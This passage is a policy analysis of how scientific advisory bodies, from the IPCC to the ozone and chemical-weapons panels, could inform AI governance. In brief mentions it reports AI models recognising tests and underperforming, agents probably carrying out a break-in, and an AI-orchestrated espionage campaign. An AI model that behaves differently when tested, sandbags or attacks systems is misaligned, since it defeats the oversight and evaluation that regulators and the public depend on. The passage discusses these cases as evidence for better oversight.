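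A government sometimes tests new models under an agreement with a single company. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes agreements that allow the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate those companies' models before release. US officials can then learn about a risk early, but other governments and scientific panels may not. There are also good reasons for secrecy. In a blog post for the network, Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. Evaluators probably have the most reason to withhold details when the results are most alarming.

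### Developers' reports and the information gap

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe the tests they ran and the risks they found. These cards can contain signals that outsiders would struggle to obtain. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked on being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model behaved worse in some tests. An outside scientist could have spotted the remarks by talking to the model, but suppressing the activity required access to its internals.

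Developers also decide most of what goes into these cards, and a reader cannot tell which tests they left out. The UN Panel says that officials depend on the data companies choose to share, which it calls an information asymmetry, and that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors put through rigorous, standardised checks. The panel concludes that without an equivalent for AI, assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

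More sharing would not fully close the gap, because tests become less useful over time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, which leaves only about five percentage points for measuring any further improvement. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private to keep the answers out of training data, but this makes it harder for others to check whether the questions are sound.

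If a model recognises a test and underperforms, whether on its own or because its developer told it to, officials receive results that are accurately recorded but misleading. The panel discusses methods that examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but using them on closed models requires developers to give trusted evaluators deeper access.

Monitoring after release would help, because real use is harder to mistake for a test. However, the panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. If anyone can download a model, its developer may not see any of its usage.

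*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that public databases mostly hold broad descriptions of what went wrong, and that outsiders cannot analyse developers' internal incident records. Developers are sometimes unaware that their own systems caused an incident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

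### What disclosure laws change

Until recently, nearly all of this disclosure was voluntary. The OECD runs an international reporting framework, launched in February 2025, through which developers describe how their practices compare with a code of conduct agreed under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. An early analysis covered submissions from 20 organisations.

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A draft of the accompanying code of practice committed signatories to reconstructing the chain of events and analysing the root cause, which is far more detail than a news article usually gives. The Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so most of those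 reports probably won't arrive for some time.

California's frontier AI law covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control at a handful of developers, and New York's will do much the same from 2027. California also requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, which makes part of the system card legally required.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. They also note that reports under the Act go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the American laws do not require public disclosure of incidents either. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. These laws should therefore improve what some regulators know about a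 few companies, but an international panel may still have to ask for the evidence.

Securities law also leaves a gap. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, and *Whose Risks Count?* compared those filings with 1,901 AI incidents. The comparison had to leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

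### How well forecasters have done

Forecasting panels can address questions for which there is no incident or test result yet. Their questions have definite answers and deadlines, so organisers can later compare the panel's probabilities with what happened.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI specialists put it at 8.6%. Several systems reached that standard in July 2025.

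A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Zero is a perfect score and 1 the worst possible:

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95
- Specialists: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84
- A guess of 50%: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

One bad miss proves little, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but this one fits a wider pattern. In a 2026 report on what experts and superforecasters expect of AI research, the institute said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

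That finding concerns only test scores and the panel's median forecast. A panel could underestimate progress on tests and still be right that companies and governments will take years to put the abilities to use. Some experts on the panel expected faster progress, but a policymaker who saw only the median would not have known how many there were or why they disagreed. An advisory body that uses such forecasts should probably report the range and ask those who expect faster progress for their reasons.

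Some expert panels produce results that no one can score against later events. In 2026, for example, Saeri and colleagues published a Delphi study in which 272 experts prioritised risks from AI. Such a ranking shows what specialists worry about.

### Foresight bodies and an early scan

Several international organisations look further ahead. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures contributed to a 2024 report that selected ten benefits, ten risks and ten policies as priorities. The risks included more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and the concentration of power. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, publishes the Science Breakthrough Radar, for which scientists describe the advances they expect in AI and many other fields in 5, 10 and 25 years. Within the UN, the Futures Lab helps agencies use foresight, and the UN Development Programme has collected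 signals of change from its staff.

These bodies are likely to miss different things. GESDA starts from laboratories, so it should be better at anticipating what AI will be able to do than how people will misuse it. Development staff may notice a scam or a failing public system that never reaches the English-language press, but they see little of what companies are building. The OECD's group drew on AI specialists, and most of the risks it listed were already known to specialists. None of the three normally publishes probabilities, so their accuracy is hard to measure.

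*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage, Avin and colleagues published in 2018, is one of the best-known early scans, and cyberattacks and manipulation were already central to it. The report covers technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and divides the threats into digital, physical and political. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, new ones possible and attacks in general better targeted.

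The group's warnings about digital threats have proved most accurate. It anticipated automated hacking, fraudulent messages tailored to each victim and impersonation with synthetic speech. The UN Panel reports that criminals have used AI to assist in cyberattacks, and voice-clone fraud is now familiar enough that Mengesha and colleagues use it as a routine example. The timing was less exact, as Anthropic did not disclose what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign until November 2025, nearly three years after the five-year window had closed.

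In politics, the 2018 group imagined fabricated videos of state leaders and propaganda aimed at individuals. Both have become much easier to produce, and the UN Panel thinks such persuasive content is gradually making public information less reliable. The panel also gives at least as much prominence to sexual deepfakes, whose targets are overwhelmingly women. The 2018 group forecast the technology well, but it was thinking mainly about national security and paid little attention to sexual deepfakes or to the people the technology would harm most directly.

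The warnings about physical threats are harder to judge. Brundage, Avin and colleagues worried about terrorists using commercial drones and about attacks by swarms of autonomous robots. Cheap drones have since become common weapons of war, but human pilots still fly many of them, so their spread only partly supports a warning about AI. The group gave no probabilities, so a reviewer could count the warning as either right or wrong.

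## How an assessment is written and approved: the climate panel

The IPCC turns a large, scattered body of research into findings that nearly every government accepts, and people who want a scientific panel on AI often name it as their model. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, established it in 1988, according to an IPCC timeline. Its members are 195 governments, which decide what the reports will cover and approve the summaries but do no research and write none of the reports.

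Scientists write the reports in three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III ways to limit it. A synthesis report then combines their findings. The last full cycle took seven years and five months, from October 2015 to March 2023.

### From outline to final draft

The 2021 Working Group I report took more than four years to complete, counting from its first planning meeting. The dates and counts below come from the IPCC's history of the report, its author records and its infographic on the review.

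| Stage | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping meeting | May 2017 | Draft outline |
| Governments agree the outline | September 2017 | Approved list of chapters |
| Choice of authors | January 2018 | 234 experts from 64 countries |
| Experts review the first draft | April to June 2019 | 23,462 comments |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | March to June 2020 | 51,387 comments |
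| Governments comment on the draft summary | May to June 2021 | 3,158 comments |
| Approval | 6 August 2021 | 30-page summary of a report of about 2,500 pages |

Governments have most influence over a report's questions at the scoping stage. Under the IPCC's published procedures (IPCC, 2018), governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected scientific leaders nominate people to draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The member governments then decide whether to commission the report, and agree its scope, schedule and budget.

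Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, but the working group's elected leaders choose them and may add other experts known for their publications. The leaders must aim for a range of views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and previous authors. The 2021 report had 234 experts, all unpaid, of whom 198 were lead authors of some kind and 36 were review editors. About 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63% were new to the panel.

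The authors assessed more than 14,000 publications. They work mainly from peer-reviewed research, although the rules allow other material if reviewers can access it. When more than one scientific view has significant support, the authors have to describe each view and the arguments for it.

Experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Each government sends one combined set of comments. Review editors, who may not write or review the chapter they oversee, check that its authors deal with every substantive comment. The 2021 report received 78,007 comments, almost 400 for each lead author. Working Groups II and III each had about 270 experts, and *IPCC made easy* (2023), a guide from the German climate institute GERICS, counts more than 56,000 comments on each of their reports.

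After publication, the panel puts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies online, so readers can look up what a government asked for and whether the authors agreed. Few outsiders will read tens of thousands of comments, but publishing them makes it riskier to interfere quietly.

### Line-by-line approval

Governments "accept" the chapters of the long report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without negotiating the wording, and the cover has to state that they have not approved the text in detail. But they "approve" the summary for policymakers, going through it line by line with the authors until no government objects. According to an IPCC factsheet (2021), the authors attend to make sure any change is scientifically sound and consistent with the chapters.

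The authors' exact power is a little unclear. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes it as a veto over changes that misrepresent the science, but the written procedures state only that the senior authors should be consulted. The authors probably have more power than the rules give them, because a summary they publicly rejected would be of little use.

These sessions are exhausting. The 2021 session took place online because of the pandemic, with more than 700 scientists and delegates. Gulf News' *234 scientists spent years working on United Nations report for free* describes Piers Forster, a climate physicist at the University of Leeds, taking questions from St Kitts, India and Saudi Arabia at four in the morning. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, notes that governments often receive the final draft a day or even an hour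 before the session opens. Such short notice is much harder for a delegation of one or two people than for a ministry with a large climate staff.

Approval can also change what the public sees. In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the Working Group III summary. The draft included figures showing emissions for each of the World Bank's four country income groups. Much of the recent growth in emissions had come from upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China.

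Several developing countries objected to the figures that grouped countries by income. The 1992 UN climate convention uses a different division, between a list of richer countries with heavier obligations and all other countries. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the income-based figures could support a demand that fast-growing economies take on more. Because approval requires consensus, the figures were cut from the summary. They remained in the full report, which few policymakers read.

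Some of the report's authors later complained in *Science* that policymakers had lost useful information. Others replied there that any way of grouping countries has political implications, so the objections were not simply an attack on the facts. Both points seem right. The emissions data were sound, but the authors had chosen the categories, and a chart of emissions per person or of emissions since 1850 would have been awkward for different countries. In this case approval removed accurate information from the summary but added nothing false. Anyone who read only the summary would still have missed one of the main changes in the world's emissions.

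### Calibrated language

The panel's authors have to use fixed terms for how sure they are, and one set of these terms describes confidence. The authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use their judgement, rather than a formula, to combine the two ratings into a level of confidence from very low to very high.

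Suppose five studies find that AI models behave better when they recognise a test, but all five examined models from the same company. Agreement would be high and the evidence limited, so the authors might assign the finding medium confidence. If they wrote only that "studies show" the effect, a minister would not know that nobody had checked other companies' models.

Where authors can estimate a probability, they use a second set of terms:

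| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%, does not exclude a probability of 95%. Confidence is separate from probability. For example, a statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

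The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the probability terms as the panel intends. In an experiment published in 2009, volunteers read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and wrote down the probability they thought each one conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even among people who had the definitions in front of them.

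A larger study by Budescu and colleagues in 2014, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, again found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than their definitions. Some participants could consult a table of definitions, as readers of the real reports can, while others saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's answers fitted the definitions better and separated the terms more clearly, although many people still misread them.

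An error of this size matters for policy because a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% will think there is a 30% chance that the finding is wrong, when the term means 10% at most. The participants were mostly members of the public. Officials who use the reports every week may do better, but ministers and journalists who see only a summary may not. Any AI panel that uses probability terms should print the numbers beside the words, since this takes almost no effort.

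That would help only where authors have a probability to report. On a question as disputed as loss of control of AI, a single probability range would hide the disagreement, so the authors would have to report low agreement and describe the competing views.

### Whether consensus makes assessments too cautious

In a 2007 article in *Science*, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that seeking consensus can hide the most serious risks, using sea level as their example. The panel's report that year projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not yet model it well. The panel disclosed the omission in the report, but a coastal planner who remembered only the numbers could easily have mistaken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

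Bommasani writes that experts find it easiest to agree on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, so any report built around agreement tends to play down extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

In 2013, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues reviewed how earlier climate projections had turned out and found that scientists had underestimated some important changes and, less often, overestimated others. They attributed this to the culture of science, which rewards restraint and makes researchers afraid of seeming alarmist, and called the result "erring on the side of least drama". If they are right, governments are not the main cause of this caution, and a panel of scientists could still be too cautious even if no government reviewed its draft.

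Some evidence suggests that the panel can correct for this. Its 2021 summary gave a likely range for sea level rise and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, with low confidence because the behaviour of ice sheets is uncertain. Governments accepted that sentence when they approved the summary line by line. The panel can agree on the most likely outcome and still report an extreme one, provided that authors put it forward and have a way to label its uncertainty.

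The main argument for approval is that governments cannot easily disown a text they have agreed to. Bommasani cites research that found the summary has a "perceived binding force", since negotiators in the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen it. The first global stocktake, a 2023 review of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement, is an example. Bill Hare, head of the research group Climate Analytics, recalls in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's timetable that the panel's authors attended the stocktake's workshops and pushed back when countries disputed how far their pledges fell short.

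This defence has limits, because a government can leave the panel, or accept a finding and not act on it. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that faster reports would increase the pressure on countries but would not change their basic calculations of interest.

Getting every government to sign is worth some lost detail when governments are tempted to deny well-established findings. But if the greater danger is that everyone overlooks an unlikely disaster, a cautious text with every government's signature may do harm.

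### The dispute over the seventh cycle

The panel began its seventh cycle in July 2023. In January 2024 its members set 2029 as the date for the synthesis report, but they have since failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish the three main reports. In earlier cycles they settled those dates less than two years after the cycle began. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, says in the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that members usually approve a timetable within minutes.

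Governments disagree about whether the panel's reports should be ready for the second global stocktake, which ends at the UN climate conference in November 2028. The scientists who chair the working groups proposed finishing all three reports by September of that year. Many European, Latin American, small-island and least developed countries want the reports in time for the conference. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have pressed for more time, and opponents of the proposal want the reports from Working Groups II and III to appear in 2029.

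Those who want more time say that a fast schedule favours rich countries. Researchers elsewhere take longer to get work published, and many cannot easily leave their jobs to do unpaid work for the panel. Overlapping reviews also strain small ministries. The record partly supports this argument. Only 47 governments, fewer than a quarter of the members, commented on the drafts of the 2021 report. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on the report's citations estimates that only 11 of the cited works were in a language other than English.

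Supporters of the faster schedule reply that it is not especially fast. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that this cycle includes fewer special reports than the last one, and Luxembourg argued that the fifth cycle is a fairer comparison than the sixth, which the pandemic delayed. The dates only partly support them. The chairs' proposal allows five years and two months from the start of the cycle to the last working group report, compared with six years in the fifth cycle and five years and one month in the fourth.

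Some participants think the calls for inclusion are an excuse for delay, since several of the countries asking for more time are major oil producers. Russia's economy ministry called that a misrepresentation and said tying the reports to a negotiation threatens the panel's independence. Kari de Pryck, who studies the panel at the University of Geneva, sees both obstruction and legitimate concerns. Zambia suggested, as a compromise, that the panel meet the 2028 date but avoid overlapping reviews and give developing countries more support.

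The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa showed the problem of capacity. It ran past its scheduled end, which made it hard for smaller delegations to stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). The chair suspended the session without a timetable or a budget. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reported that members resumed online in December and agreed a budget for 2027, but put off the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027.

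The panel has also lost its biggest funder, the United States. In early 2025, US officials missed a session for the first time, after their government reportedly barred them from attending. On 7 January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the country would leave 66 international organisations. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) lists the IPCC and the UN climate convention among them.

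The panel appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries in August 2025, and they are already drafting. Governments decide by consensus, which gives the finished summaries much of their authority but has also allowed a minority of members to hold up the schedule for almost three years.

### An IPCC for AI

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. The phrase has been popular since, but it can mean anything from a group of respected experts to the IPCC's full procedure involving 195 governments.

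An AI panel could adopt several parts of the procedure with little change. It could take nominations openly and publish how it chose its members. It could also release review comments with the authors' replies, appoint editors to check those replies, define its terms for uncertainty and describe minority views. None of this requires government approval, and most of it could fit within a year.

The full sequence is too slow for AI. The minimum review periods in the rules add up to about five months, not counting the time needed for revisions. For the 2021 report, 17 months passed between the start of the second review and approval, partly because of the pandemic. The best score on the AI benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose more than fivefold in about the same length of time. Authors could update the text along the way, but most reviewers would have commented on a draft about much weaker systems.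 Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise the computing thresholds in AI rules as often as every couple of months, which no process of this kind could support.

The climate panel was once much faster. Its first cycle took 21 months, and each completed cycle since then has taken longer than the one before:

| Cycle | Start | Synthesis report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
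| Second | February 1992 | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | September 1997 | September 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |

The literature grew enormously over those decades, and so did the number of authors and reviewers. An AI panel that starts with a yearly report could slow down in the same way unless it limits the length and scope of its reports.

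The climate panel also has a shorter format, the technical paper, which the parties to the climate convention can request on a particular question. Reviewers get as little as four weeks, and governments comment on the text without approving it. The authors can record a government's unresolved objection in a footnote. But a technical paper may draw only on reports the panel has already completed, so the format is poorly suited to new findings, though it works well for explaining known ones. An AI panel could borrow the format if it dropped that restriction.

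The rules on evidence would cause more trouble for an AI panel. Climate researchers publish most of what an assessment needs, but AI companies often do not. The climate panel's rules let reviewers ask to see any unpublished material a draft cites. If a company showed an AI panel its test results in confidence, it could not let hundreds of reviewers read them, so the authors would have to leave the results out or ask readers to take them on trust.

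Line-by-line approval is probably the part of the climate panel's process that would transfer worst to AI. A chart grouping dangerous test results by the developer's home country would face the same kind of objection as the emissions figures in Berlin, and the countries with the most to lose would include the United States and China. Claims about AI systems might also be out of date by the time governments approved them. The existing AI bodies have avoided this step. The Safety Report's experts decide its text, and the UN Panel's members work by broad agreement among themselves. The drawback is that no government has formally endorsed their findings.

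Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, proposes to start with the scientists. He distinguishes gathering evidence, which he thinks the Safety Report does well, from getting experts to agree on what it means, which he thought nobody was organising when he wrote, before the UN Panel existed. His candidate is NeurIPS, the largest of the main AI research conferences, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He suggests three inexpensive pilots:

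- A standing working group would lead discussions through the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track, for one year, would invite papers that survey scientists' views, reconcile conflicting evidence or develop methods for reaching agreement.
- A public debate on a disputed question would take place at the conference, with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after it.

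He picks two questions on which scientific agreement would help regulators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", but experts have not agreed which tests qualify. They also disagree about whether the amount of computation used in training is a good enough sign of risk to decide which models a law should cover. Both questions are narrower than whether to regulate AI at all, and research could help answer them.

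Bommasani expects the objection that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the risks may still agree on how to measure them. For example, experts who disagreed about openly released models came to accept that the right measure is the risk such a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. His hope is reasonable, but the comparison with climate is generous, because climate scientists could argue over shared records of temperature and carbon dioxide, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether their tests measure the right thing.

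Industry influence is a bigger weakness in the plan. Bommasani acknowledges that companies help fund NeurIPS, and that their staff attend in large numbers and serve among its leaders. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. Those rules keep reviewers away from their colleagues' papers, but in a discussion of which safety tests the law should require, a large share of the participants may work for companies that would have to run the tests.

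The pilots also give governments no part in choosing the questions, whereas the climate panel agrees its questions with governments before anyone starts writing. Participants at a conference could therefore agree on something no regulator needs to know. The debate with surveys still seems worth trying first, because it is cheap and has a measurable result. If the organisers surveyed the same people each time and reported company employees' answers separately, they would learn whether a structured argument brings experts' views closer together and whether the views of employees and other experts shift in the same direction.

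## Advisory bodies attached to treaties: ozone, chemical weapons and biodiversity

The climate panel is separate from the UN climate convention, and countries negotiating under the convention can choose whether to use the panel's reports. Some treaties have their own scientific advisers, who report to officials or meetings with a role in changing the treaty's rules. These advisers know who their audience is and often know in advance what it will have to decide. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, links scientific advice to its rules unusually closely.

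### The ozone panels and the adjustment clause

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the countries that have joined it to assess its controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer and the chemicals that reach it, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how extra ultraviolet light affects people and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out whether users can do without a chemical, and at what cost. Because the governments themselves must carry out the assessment, a country that dislikes a report still has to attend a meeting that discusses it.

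Many of the technology panel's experts work for companies that make or use the chemicals. Atmospheric scientists could show that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy ozone, but they were unlikely to know whether an electronics factory could clean its circuit boards with something else. The industry experts serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests. They sit alongside competitors, academics and officials, who can challenge a claim that a change is impossible. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives the panel much of the credit for the treaty's progress because it gave governments believable advice on how fast they could cut.

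The parties can act on such advice quickly. Under Article 2, they can adopt a decision called an adjustment to tighten the limits on a chemical the Protocol already covers. They must first try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment then binds every party, normally six months after formal notification, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

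The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its assessment panels first reported in 1989. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower than tightening limits on one already covered, because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

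The system has worked less smoothly where users had no easy replacement. In 2005, industrialised countries were due to give up methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests, but they could request exemptions for critical uses. A committee of the technology panel judged the requests. After the parties held an extraordinary meeting on the subject in 2004, the United States received exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 baseline.

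### CFC-11, from signal to result

The Protocol limits a quantity that countries can calculate:

consumption = production + imports − exports.

They multiply each amount by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is its effect on ozone compared with that of the same mass of CFC-11. A country that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical with a potential of 0.5, imports 20 tonnes and exports 60 has consumed 60 tonnes, which counts as 30 tonnes after weighting.

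Governments report these figures themselves, so a factory operating in secret does not appear in them. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly in insulating foam and refrigeration. The parties agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling more slowly since 2012.

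A year's emissions equal the change in the atmospheric stock plus the amount that breaks down during the year:

E = ΔB + B/τ,

where B is the stock, ΔB its change over the year and τ the average lifetime of the gas, roughly 55 years. Suppose the stock is 5,800 thousand tonnes and falls by 50 thousand in a year. About 105 thousand tonnes must have broken down, so somebody released about 55 thousand. A few years later the stock is 5,500 thousand tonnes and falls by only 32 thousand. This time 100 thousand tonnes broke down, so emissions were 68 thousand. Part of the slowdown is natural, since a smaller stock loses less each year, but the rest implies 13 thousand tonnes of extra emissions.

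These are round numbers, chosen to resemble the real ones. With a more careful model, Montzka and his colleagues estimated the increase at 13 thousand tonnes a year, plus or minus 5 thousand, or about 25%. They warned that the true increase might be as little as half that because of changes in the upper atmosphere. Leaks from old equipment did not seem to explain the increase, so they suspected unreported production, probably in eastern Asia.

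In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in China had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues published atmospheric evidence of where the emissions came from. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of the wind, to trace the polluted air to its source. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody could locate the source of the rest with confidence, partly because much of the world is too far from a suitable station.

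The parties had already responded at their November 2018 meeting in Quito, where they asked the scientific panel to summarise the evidence and the technology panel to investigate possible sources. The technology panel thought insulating foam was the most likely use. China inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. The parties did not need the adjustment clause, because the production was already illegal.

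Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and his colleagues reported in 2021 that annual emissions had dropped by 18 thousand tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52 thousand, close to the 2008–2012 average. A companion paper found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. Some damage will continue because the illegal foam contains CFC-11 that will leak out for decades.

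Emissions fell soon after the inspections and in the same region, which is good evidence that enforcement worked. The fall is weaker evidence that the panels helped, because it began before they had finished their work for the parties. Research published in a journal, a campaign group's investigation and pressure on one government seem to have caused much of the fall. But the emissions were a violation only because of the treaty's ban, and the treaty's regular meetings let other countries ask China about them.

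Scientists could measure the gas on remote islands, but the paper reporting the change in its trend still came about five years after the change. The researchers first had to rule out ordinary variation in the atmosphere.

### The chemical weapons board

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also provides for scientific advisers. The Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, who serve as individuals and advise the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that implements the convention. The Director-General passes the advice on with comments. OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), for example, is a note from the Director-General to the Executive Council, a rotating group of member governments. In slides on the board's AI work, the OPCW (2026) leaves political considerations to the Director-General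 and the member states.

This route spares the scientists from having to negotiate, but it puts an official between them and the governments. A report from the board also doesn't oblige member governments to review their rules, whereas the ozone treaty requires a review every four years. The board does prepare a longer report for the review conferences that member governments hold about every five years.

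The board's advice can still inform binding decisions. After the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the Director-General asked the board about new types of nerve agent. In November 2019, member states agreed to add Novichok agents to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, the first change to those lists. The attack and proposals from several governments probably mattered more than the board's advice, but member states had a technical body to consult and a procedure for changing the lists.

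AI creates a problem for any system based on lists. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to favour toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, so the experiment provides little evidence of how hard they would be to produce.

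The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including newly designed ones that are on no list. However, routine declarations and inspections concentrate on listed chemicals and certain kinds of factory, so an unlisted chemical weapon could escape notice.

The board had followed the subject for years. It noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, discussed AI at a workshop in 2017 and covered it in part of a section of its 2018 report, which recommended further assessment. In July 2024 the Director-General announced a temporary working group on AI. The group had 15 members from 14 countries, worked through 2025 and heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited outside experts. It met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, with funding from the EU and the United States.

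The group concluded in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI is already speeding up the search for workable ways to make chemicals, and that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic ones. It was particularly interested in automated laboratories, some of which customers can operate remotely. A weapons programme that needed fewer skilled chemists might leave fewer of the signs governments have traditionally looked for. Most automated laboratories are still in advanced research settings, but the group expects them to spread.

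It made 16 recommendations, including that the OPCW should keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and should warn those companies about the risks. It also recommended that the OPCW identify signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise, such as unusual patterns of queries. Half of the recommendations come under verification and staff readiness, and most of those concern how the OPCW could use AI itself, for instance to process members' declarations.

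None of the 16 would change the lists or put a binding duty on an AI company. The convention binds states, and the OPCW has no authority over software developers, but a government could use the findings to write its own rules. The group also concluded that a single, time-limited assessment would not be enough, and recommended continued monitoring through regular reviews, expert meetings or new subgroups of the board.

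### The missing board for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has neither an equivalent of the OPCW nor a standing scientific board. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001. In 2022 its members decided to develop a mechanism to review relevant science and advise them, a decision that the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces. They asked a working group, which is open to all members and decides by consensus, to design the mechanism.

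In February 2024 the IAP, a global network of science academies, brought 38 technical experts from 32 countries to Trieste for a trial run of a possible advisory body, with AI as the subject. They considered how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation, and called for continuous review of AI trends relevant to biology. The exercise suggests that finding willing experts is not the main obstacle to setting up such a body, although the experts met for only two days, without government negotiators, and did not address the hardest questions.

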